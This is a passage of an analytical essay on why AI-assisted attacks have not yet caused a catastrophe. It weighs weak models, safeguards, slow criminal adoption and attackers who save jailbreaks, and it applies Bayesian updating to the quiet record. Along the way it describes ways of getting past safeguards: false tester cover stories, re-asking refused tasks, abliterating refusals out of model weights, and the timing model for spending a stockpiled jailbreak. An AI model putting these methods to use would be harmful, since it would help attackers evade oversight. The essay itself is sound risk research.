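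Others reply that there are bigger obstacles than the hours a jailbreak takes. Finding one can take many suspicious requests, which gives the company more chances to notice. A novice may also be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. And ten hours may be too low an estimate for the best-defended models. Testers in one such discussion estimated that getting past a company's biology filters took around 40 hours, and said that the company fixed the flaw after they reported it.

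Forty hours would still be only 2% of the project, so the risk of getting caught is the better answer. That risk matters less for an attacker who uses an open-weight model. If the critics are right about how little time is needed, safeguards did little to stop well-organised groups. In that case, there must have been no catastrophe mostly because the models added too little, or because few such groups were trying.

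### Whether the reply could ever fail

Pessimists can give this reply about every new model. If nothing terrible happens in 2027, they can say that year's models were too weak, and then say the same about 2028. "Too weak" would then mean only "no catastrophe yet", and the reply would fit any record. Past warnings about biological risk give this objection some support. Developers warned in mid-2025 that their models might help extremists, a trial found little benefit for novices, and pessimists could then predict the harm for a later date.

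The opposite mistake is to infer future risks only from past experience. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, and it is right that a new kind of disaster has no past record. But people can use this warning to defend a false alarm as easily as a true one, so pessimists need a more specific argument.

Pessimists can meet the objection by stating in advance how capable a model must be to do great harm, and by measuring that capability separately from harm. This has partly happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. One criterion is that the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level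 goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. If 2027 and 2028 pass without great harm, pessimists who accept that threshold can no longer say that the models of late 2026 were unable to hack.

They could still credit safeguards, which have also improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models would provide a cleaner test because their safeguards can be removed. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds for hacking, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra should appear between about March and July 2027.

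In biology, forecasters made predictions before the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. According to Hong and colleagues, they predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the central tasks. Far fewer people in both groups did. METR says that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. So evidence can change the views of at least some people who worry about AI and biology.

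The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Stephen Casper and colleagues in October 2026, is the most deliberate attempt to make such warnings testable. One of those colleagues, Antonia Juelich, interviewed the former Boko Haram members. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack, sketches two hypothetical scenarios, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

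If that attack comes and looks quite unlike what Casper and colleagues predicted, they will have been wrong about how AI leads to terrorism, even though the attack itself would seem to prove the pessimists right. This is a useful commitment. But a prediction about how an attack will happen can't fail while no attack happens. The pessimists also need predictions that could fail without one, and the evidence on capability suggests several observations that should count against them:

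- A new laboratory trial, with models from late 2026 or later, finds no more benefit for novices than the first one did. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift. Starting from the internet group's 6.6%, a rise of that size would more than triple the odds of success, and by Hong and colleagues' calculations a trial as large as theirs would have at least a 73% chance of detecting it.
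- Models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra keep failing against networks where security staff respond to the attack. That would mean the simulated networks had exaggerated the danger.
- Open-weight models with the same hacking ability circulate for years, and the worst cyberattacks do no more damage than they did before.
- Smaller harms stop growing while models continue to improve. AI Lab Watch expects that everyone would notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic. Reported AI-assisted cyberattacks have kept rising so far, as the pessimists would expect.

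## Monitoring, delay and waiting attackers as other explanations

A safeguard that someone has beaten may still have stopped most of the people who tried, though optimists and pessimists both tend to count it as a failure. If so, the lack of a catastrophe is partly due to developers who took the worst case seriously. Harm could also be low so far because criminals are slow to take up new tools, or because some attackers are saving their best jailbreaks for more powerful models. Under each explanation, harm should appear in different places and at different times, so the record can help to tell them apart.

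### Safeguards as a nuisance

OpenAI describes the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from early 2026, as layers designed to "impede and disrupt threat actors". The company had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but added them because it couldn't rule that out. A safeguard can achieve the modest aim of impeding attackers even if a skilled tester gets past it in an afternoon.

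A jailbreak gets the attacker an answer, but the developer may notice the conversation afterwards and ban the account. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, staff also use what they learn from such cases to improve the classifiers. An attacker therefore risks losing both the account and the jailbreak with each use.

Suppose a weapons project takes 100 conversations with a model, and monitoring catches only one harmful conversation in 100. The project would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing unnoticed, so monitoring would still interrupt nearly two thirds of such projects. If it caught one harmful conversation in 20, fewer than 1% of projects would finish unnoticed.

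The real effect is probably smaller, because the chances of being caught in each conversation aren't independent. An attacker who has hidden their purpose well enough for ten conversations will often get through the next ten in the same way. A ban also may not end a project. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application was back within days.

Many of the attackers Anthropic caught had posed as security testers. Developers can also make this lie useless by having the model refuse real testers too. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block penetration testing, exploit development and similar work until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Real testers then have to use other tools.

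Nobody knows how many people such measures have deterred. Anthropic can describe attackers who had some success, but someone who gives up after a few refusals leaves no incident to report.

The history of safeguards offers a little evidence about why no catastrophe has occurred. In 2024, basic jailbreaks worked on every model AISI had tested, so safeguards probably explain little of the absence of catastrophes up to then, and the weakness of the models explains more. From mid-2025, developers began to warn that their models might be dangerous, and the best safeguards became much harder to beat, at least for biology. Catastrophes could have been absent throughout because models were weak at first and safeguards were better later, and a count of catastrophes alone couldn't show when the explanation changed.

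### Models that nobody can monitor

Open-weight models are a more direct comparison because they have neither monitoring nor lasting safeguards. If safeguards have prevented a lot of harm, we would expect people who want to cause harm to have moved to these models.

Many users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that as of November 2025, a search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, found about 7,000 that someone had deliberately tuned to lack safeguards. (Abliteration means editing a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse requests.) The count doesn't measure how capable the models are, and many are probably variants of the same few originals, but an attacker needs only one capable model.

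Some recent models hardly need tampering. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the testers asked again.

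NIST, the American standards agency, found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but this does little to stop people who run the model themselves.

Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to finish safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The checks don't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their result is consistent with outsiders' findings on GLM-5.2.

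### How far behind the open models are

A model without safeguards is a fair comparison only if it is also capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

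The gap in hacking is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a gap of 5.7 months, from a study by Lyptus Research.

Even these figures may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks covering a range of abilities and estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data.

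By these measures, open-weight models became seriously useful for hacking only in mid-2026. In AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. GLM-5.3 followed in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the testing company Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In eWeek's figures, it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at building attacks that exploit them (54.4% against 78.0%).

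GLM-5.3 can still build some attacks cheaply. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for security fixes before the updates reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from the fixes to the flaws, then write attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a particular web page. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

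In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean the agencies accept that nobody can now keep malicious actors from getting AI's offensive abilities.

### Leaving out the dangerous skill

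The developer of an open-weight model has one safeguard that partly survives the download, which is to avoid teaching the model the dangerous skill in the first place. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

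| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version was still more than twice as successful as its predecessor, and the company's restraint did little to keep attackers from getting something better, since they could download DeepSeek's model.

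Removing dangerous material from training data may work better for biology than for hacking. Casper describes a study in which a model trained with much less biohazard information was about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as models protected by earlier methods. Safeguards added after training typically failed within a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of retraining. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so a model that codes well can probably work out a good deal about it without having studied attacks. The knowledge needed to make a particular virus is more specialised and should be easier to leave out.

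### How much harm has moved

Harm has clearly moved to open models in one area, the generation of child sexual abuse images. Casper cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, that offenders prefer open-source models for this purpose. The models run offline on the offender's own device, where there is little chance of anyone moderating or detecting the content. The safeguards explanation predicts this shift, although the harm comes from image generators and doesn't require the expert help that making a weapon does.

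The evidence on hacking is mixed. At least one hacker chose DeepSeek because other companies' safeguards had got in the way, and the attacker in Operation Snowball also used a DeepSeek model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by late June hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, and that some had got the model to explain how to bypass its limits. But many attackers kept using Claude over the same months, where Anthropic could see them.

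Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, asks whether open-weight models have proved less harmful than people feared. Early in the autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. People who warned of disaster had in effect made a falsifiable prediction, which Lambert expected to fail.

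As of October 30, Lambert stood by most of this, but nervously. Many newly disclosed critical flaws, nicknamed "Black October", had strained the specialists who respond to attacks, and reports of hacks were increasing. Lambert still thinks people can cope, if imperfectly, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. With the Firefox attacks, for example, a criminal would also have to get people to visit the malicious page.

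Lambert also mentions a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and links to an October 29 TechCrunch story about hackers suspected of stealing billions. If the theft was that large and a model made it possible, it would exceed the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Lambert offers no evidence that the thieves used a model, and notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of large thefts. The incident therefore doesn't belong in the record yet, although it is the case most likely to change the count.

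Lambert's argument about a leak in April also leaves out what defenders did in the meantime. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview, when some of that software was presumably already safer. A quiet September therefore can't show that a leak in April would have been harmless. Precautions taken with closed models may partly explain the calm around open-weight ones.

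Defenders can do more with a longer lead. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (February 2026) quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought that by 2028 an army of superintelligent closed systems would probably discover any terrorists building a bioweapon with an open-weight model. The essay objects that closed models aren't far enough ahead for that. A lead of three to seven months supports the objection, since setting up worldwide surveillance takes much longer than finding flaws in software.

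The comparison has weaknesses besides undetected misuse of open-weight models. Attackers had little reason to switch to those models while a false cover story still worked on Claude. If few of them switched, that might show only that the safeguards on closed models were too weak to drive them away.

The best open-weight models can also be hard to run. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people would have to rent hardware or use a hosting company that could keep records. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. Cost is less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that a long attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

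The evidence supports a modest version of the safeguards explanation. Safeguards have pushed some offenders towards open-weight models and slowed others down. They can't be the only thing preventing a catastrophe, because attackers have had several months with a capable hacking model that has almost no safeguards. But several months is a short time, and there is no similar evidence for biology, where nobody has shown that an open-weight model can enable a novice to complete the laboratory work.

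### Criminals need time to learn

Even a criminal with a capable model and no safeguards has to learn what the model is good for, when not to believe it, and how to fit it into an existing operation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly in *AI as Normal Technology* that, across the whole economy, people and organisations adopt AI much more slowly than the technology improves.

The steep yearly rise in the attacks that Miessler lists fits this, since a new tool spreading through a population would produce such a rise. But better models or more attentive reporters would too, so we can't identify the cause from the rise alone.

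A stronger sign is that most attackers used Claude for less than the best attackers showed it could do. By September 2025, a state-sponsored group was using Claude for most of the tactical work in its break-ins. Yet most of the malicious accounts that Guru and colleagues studied from the year to March 2026 used Claude to develop malware, and few used it inside a victim's network. Some of these people may not have wanted to do more, since a person who sells malware doesn't need to break into anything.

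Armed groups also need time to learn, and one that has to train its commanders in jailbreaking and set up AI teams, as Boko Haram did, will lag behind the newest model.

Finding out about a new model takes much less time. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and hackers were discussing how to jailbreak it that month. AI agents may shorten the rest of the process, because they do more of the work that attackers once had to learn to do themselves.

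If slow adoption explains why there has been little harm so far, harm should keep rising for some time even if nobody releases a better model. In April 2026, a model took over the whole of AISI's small, weakly defended network for the first time. If criminals need a year to make use of a new ability, the first serious attacks that depend on this one would come around April 2027, so their absence so far would mean very little.

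But these delays are typical of criminals in general, and a single fast adopter could cause a catastrophe. The espionage group of 2025 adopted AI agents well before most others did. Slow adoption is therefore a good explanation for why only 27 attacks were recorded in 2024, but a much weaker one for why no attacker since then has caused a catastrophe.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

The most alarming explanation is that some attackers already have excellent jailbreaks and are waiting to use them. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, points out that using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix. An attacker who expects much better models soon might prefer to keep a jailbreak secret until it can unlock something more valuable. If attackers are waiting, today's attacks would make safeguards look stronger than they are.

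The essay turns this into a small mathematical model. Suppose an attacker waits *D* months before using a jailbreak. The jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so the chance that it still works is 2^(−*D*/*h*). Meanwhile the capability of AI models doubles every *t* months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. After *D* months, a working jailbreak is worth 1 + *D*/*t* times as much. The expected value of waiting is the product:

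2^(−*D*/*h*) × (1 + *D*/*t*)

Each extra month of waiting costs the attacker a constant share of this value, because the jailbreak may stop working. In calculus terms the share is ln 2/*h*, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The extra month also adds a share of 1/(*t* + *D*), because AI models improve. That gain shrinks as *D* grows, since one more unit of value matters less to someone who already has several. The attacker should strike when the gain has fallen to the level of the cost:

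1/(*t* + *D*) = ln 2/*h*, which gives *D* = *h*/ln 2 − *t*

If the answer is negative, the gain is too small from the start and the attacker should strike at once.

For the doubling time, the essay uses 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. METR's estimate in November 2026 was shorter, 3.6 months. The Decoder reports 5.7 months for hacking tasks alone, which is arguably closer to what an attacker cares about. The half-life is a guess in every row of this table:

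| Half-life of the jailbreak | Capability doubling time | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.3 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 months | 13.7 months | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 5.7 months | 11.6 months | 51% | 1.6 times |
| 2 months | 4.3 months | None | 100% | The same |

The shorter doubling time from METR hardly changes the result. It lengthens the delay by 0.7 months, and a jailbreak with a half-life of two months is still not worth saving. The half-life matters much more. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an attacker gains by waiting only if the half-life is longer than about two and a half months.

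Nobody has measured the half-life of a secret jailbreak. Research cited in the essay found that software flaws known only to an attacker last a median of about five years. With a half-life that long and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the best delay would be nearly seven years. But jailbreaks probably don't last as long. Developers replace their models every few months, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the best-defended models among hundreds of combinations of known techniques. An attacker also has to keep testing a jailbreak to know that it still works, and each test gives the developer a chance to notice it.

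The assumption about value matters even more. Suppose the value of a jailbreak doubled whenever capability did. If the jailbreak's half-life were longer than that doubling time, its expected value would rise forever and the attacker would never strike. If a jailbroken model can already do everything the attacker needs, there is no reason to wait. The 13-month answer depends on choosing a growth rate between these two cases, and the essay acknowledges that the real rate could be faster or slower.

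The essay also sets the value of a jailbreak at one unit on the day the attacker finds it, whether that day is in 2024 or 2026. If the value has instead been growing linearly since some earlier date, the best wait is shorter by the number of months since that date. With a half-life of 12 months and a doubling time of 4.3 months, anyone who found a jailbreak more than 13 months after the growth began would do best to use it immediately.

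Real attackers also risk more by waiting than the one in the essay, who can lose only the jailbreak. A criminal may get arrested, run short of money or lose interest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of these happens in any six months. Combined with a jailbreak half-life of 12 months, that gives an effective half-life of four months and reduces the best delay from 13 months to about six weeks. A government agency can wait longer, which is presumably why the essay discusses very well-funded groups.

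An attacker might also use a jailbreak quietly a few times now and keep it for later, which the calculation doesn't allow for. Waiting makes sense only for closed models. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak keeps working on those copies even after it has been used. Nobody would save the public jailbreaks that worked on most models until 2025 either, because the developers already knew about them.

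The essay calls it "reasonably likely" that some groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. The closest known case is the universal jailbreak that Pliny the Liberator claimed to have and withheld. But Pliny breaks models in public and isn't known to be planning an attack. The attackers who have been caught mostly used whatever worked at the time, but this is weak evidence against stockpiling because anyone still waiting hasn't yet done anything to get caught for.

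The essay describes a more plausible version of the idea, one without a secret stockpile. Some people with strong hacking skills may not have tried to jailbreak models yet because the models weren't useful enough to them. As models improve, these people would start trying, and their attacks could be much better than the ones testers and companies have seen. This explanation is close to the pessimists' claim that earlier models were too weak, but it also predicts that safeguards will fail more often as better attackers arrive.

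If attackers were waiting for a big improvement, a burst of unfamiliar jailbreaks should follow the release of a much more capable model. Claude Fable 5 was an obvious opportunity in June 2026, but Anthropic found no malicious hacking on it up to August. Someone could reply after every release that attackers are waiting for an even better model, but this becomes less plausible the longer they wait, because saved jailbreaks stop working. If their half-life is 12 months, only one in eight of the jailbreaks saved three years ago would still work today.

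## How far years without a catastrophe should shift a probability

Weak models, effective safeguards, slow criminals and patient attackers would each weaken the evidence, because fewer of the past few years would then have tested what people can do with a capable, jailbroken model. A short calculation shows how much this matters and where else people can disagree.

### Updating on a quiet record

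Suppose only two hypotheses are possible, with rates invented for this example. On the alarming one, capable, jailbreakable models cause an average of 0.5 catastrophes a year, or one every two years. On the mild one, they cause an average of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

A prior is how probable someone thought each hypothesis was before looking at the record. The likelihood is how probable the record would be if a given hypothesis were true. Odds are the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is 1 to 4. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

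If catastrophes happen at random at a steady rate *r*, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Kipping (2021), in *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, applies the same formula to a strange signal that astronomers detect once and then never again. Four quiet years would have a 14% chance on the alarming hypothesis and a 92% chance on the mild one. For any *T*, the ratio is:

e^(−0.5*T*) / e^(−0.02*T*) = e^(−0.48*T*)

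*T* is effective exposure, which counts only the time when models were both breakable and capable enough. The table shows the probability of the alarming hypothesis given that no catastrophe has occurred, for three possible starting dates and three priors.

| Exposure began | *T* | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 4 years | 13% | 57% | 2% |
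| Mid-2025, when developers stopped relying on their models' weakness | 1.5 years | 33% | 81% | 5% |
| Mid-2026, when open-weight models became seriously useful for hacking | 0.5 years | 44% | 88% | 8% |

Two people who start at 50% and accept both rates can correctly arrive at 13% and 44% only because they disagree about when models became dangerous. Priors also matter a great deal, but people hold them before looking at the record. Once two people accept the same rates, they can disagree about how much the record should change their minds only if they disagree about *T*.

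A year can also count as only a fraction of a year. Suppose the yearly risk of a cyberattack catastrophe is proportional to the number of AI-assisted attacks. Miessler's list has 289 attacks since 2023, and the 2026 pace is about 200 a year, so the whole period counts as about 1.4 years at that pace. That would put *T* for hacking close to the middle row. For a novice trying to make a virus, *T* may still be zero, in which case the absence of a catastrophe so far provides no evidence about that risk.

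### Changing the rates

The alarming rate matters almost as much as *T*. Here the prior is 50% and the mild rate stays at 0.02 a year:

| Alarming rate | *T* = 4 years | *T* = 1.5 years | *T* = 0.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | 0.04% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.5 a year | 13% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.1 a year | 42% | 47% | 49% |

Someone who expected two catastrophes a year from the first release of ChatGPT onwards was almost certainly wrong, but someone who expected one a decade has hardly any reason to reconsider. The choice of mild rate makes little difference. With *T* at four years, cutting it from 0.02 to 0.002 a year lowers the resulting probability only from 13% to 12%.

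Published estimates for biological attacks are much lower than any of the invented alarming rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports how 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With those two rates in the formula, four years without such an epidemic would lower a 50% prior to 49%. Lowering it to 13% would take about 160 years without one.

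So for epidemics, it hardly matters who is right about *T*. The same experts put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and DNA suppliers had to screen orders. If they are right, these precautions would cut the risk by about two thirds, but nobody could tell from a few years of history whether they had worked.

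### What zero events can rule out

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines safety arguments about a particle collider, distinguishes a bound on a risk from an estimate of it. After *T* years with no catastrophe, the upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*T*, by the same rule that limited what could be concluded from FAR.AI's zeros. The bound is 0.75 catastrophes a year after four years of exposure, two a year after 1.5 years, and six a year after half a year.

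The paper suggests asking whether we would be happy to go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound. Here the bound is three catastrophes every four years, which nobody would accept. Optimists believe the rate is far lower, but for reasons other than the years without a catastrophe, mainly that few people want mass death and that laboratory work is difficult.

*Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) considers a person who starts by treating every possible rate of events as equally likely. After *T* years with no events, that person should expect 1/*T* events a year. Half a year without a catastrophe would lead them to expect two a year, which is hard to take seriously. Over such a short period, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, which is the person's starting assumption about the rate.

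### Rare events can still do most of the harm

A low frequency of catastrophes doesn't limit how severe each one can be. If the mild hypothesis is right but each catastrophe kills a million people, the expected toll is 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 deaths a year. That is 800 times the toll if the alarming hypothesis is right and each catastrophe kills 50 people, which is 0.5 × 50 = 25 deaths a year.

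Assuming that every catastrophe kills a million people is extreme. If only one in 100 did, catastrophes of that size would account for 200 expected deaths a year. Years without a catastrophe provide no basis for choosing between these assumptions, because average severity is usually estimated by dividing total losses by the number of events, and both are zero here.

The biosecurity experts' figures show the same thing as Righetti's. Nobody would notice for decades if the annual probability rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the rise would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

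An optimist may be right that catastrophes are rare but wrong to conclude that the risk is small, because risk also depends on severity. Pessimists have to defend their assumptions about severity too, since a large enough assumed death toll can make any tiny probability alarming.

### When smaller incidents predict larger ones

The record of smaller harms has grown quickly, and both optimists and pessimists can learn from it. The simplest assumption is that every attack has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe. With 200 AI-assisted cyberattacks a year, a chance of one in 400 per attack would give the alarming rate of 0.5 catastrophes a year, and a chance of one in 10,000 would give the mild rate of 0.02. If the number of attacks doubled, both rates would double.

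The 289 attacks are too few to tell these apart. Even if one attack in 400 became a catastrophe, the chance of having seen none so far would be about even.

The assumption is reasonable when large incidents happen in the same way as small ones but spread further. A criminal who steals from one company through its cloud provider might, with the same method and more luck, reach hundreds of the provider's customers. Growth in the largest incidents would be a better warning than growth in the total. So would attackers getting AI to carry out the later stages of an attack, because those stages turn access into damage.

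Growth in small incidents is a poor guide to the chance of a large one when the growth comes from better reporting, or when the large event needs a different motive or ability. A thousand more romance scams would provide almost no evidence about the chance of an epidemic. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* separately models one kind of large event, in which AI helps attackers develop data-damaging worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. A worm spreads by itself, so one release can do more harm than thousands of ordinary break-ins, and counting those break-ins may give little warning of it.

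Wider use can also raise the number of incidents. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, attributes a surge in AI harm incidents to wider deployment and use. More use might well bring more large incidents too, but it doesn't mean that each use has become more dangerous.

Small incidents also matter in their own right. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) notes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single large events, whereas cybercrime causes damage through many separate ones.

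### A rate that keeps changing

The formula assumes a steady rate, which is hard to defend when models improve so quickly. Robot engineers have a similar problem because, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), they normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. AI developers replace their models every few months whether or not anything has gone wrong, so a record without catastrophes also goes out of date.

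If the danger doubles every year, a year at half of today's danger counts as half a year of exposure at today's level, the year before that as a quarter, and so on. Added up continuously over the entire past, this comes to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 years. Another quiet year wouldn't increase the total, because the danger would have doubled again. Even decades without a catastrophe would therefore never provide more than about 1.44 years' worth of evidence about the current models.

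The limit is shorter if danger grows faster. If danger doubled every 3.6 months, as the length of tasks that models can complete does by METR's measure, the limit would be about five months. There is no good evidence that danger grows that fast, since a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as likely to help cause a catastrophe, and defenders use better models too.

Growth in the rate matters even more for the future. At a steady rate of 0.02 catastrophes a year, the chance of at least one in the next five years is about 10%, but if the rate starts at 0.02 and doubles every year, the chance is about 59%.

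Catastrophes may also come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new method of attack or a model reaches a new level of ability, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the average is still 0.5 a year, but catastrophes come in groups of five about once a decade. The chance of four years without one is then 67%, instead of 14%, so four quiet years are much less reassuring.

### What forecasters expect

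Forecasters can take account of all this informally, and some have given numbers. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions between May 19 and June 10, 2026. One question asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The medians were:

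| Group | Probability by the end of 2050 | Equivalent steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 62% | 4% a year |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 5% a year |
| General public | 35% | 2% a year |

The last column converts each group's forecast to a yearly rate, assuming the rate is constant. All three rates are far closer to the mild hypothesis than to the alarming one. At 4% a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is 85%, so the record so far gives the experts little reason to change their forecast.

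The question also covers much more than jailbreaks. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They considered deliberate weaponization by people and transport accidents less likely. The rate for catastrophic misuse alone should therefore be lower than the table suggests, although the question's damage threshold is 100 times the one used here.

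Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. For the experts, that implies a roughly 15% chance that it happens by then.

The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sound much more worried. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current trends continued. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a figure of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities alone. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which should make it less likely than in the other survey. But the definition also included intangible harms, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. Those may explain much of the difference, and counting deaths or dollars could not confirm or refute a forecast about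 them.

The Forecasting Research Institute panel also predicted financial losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert's forecasts depend on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
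| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts imply growth of about 14% a year to 2031 with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress, so the median expert expects growth to slow in both cases. The totals include crimes that involve no AI, and they could reach $70 billion without any single attack doing $1 billion of damage.

Forecasters expect the risk of the very largest catastrophes to rise. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of predictions by four leading AI models. In September, their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. These forecasts imply that the average annual risk from the end of the first year through 2030 is about 14 times the risk in the first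 year.

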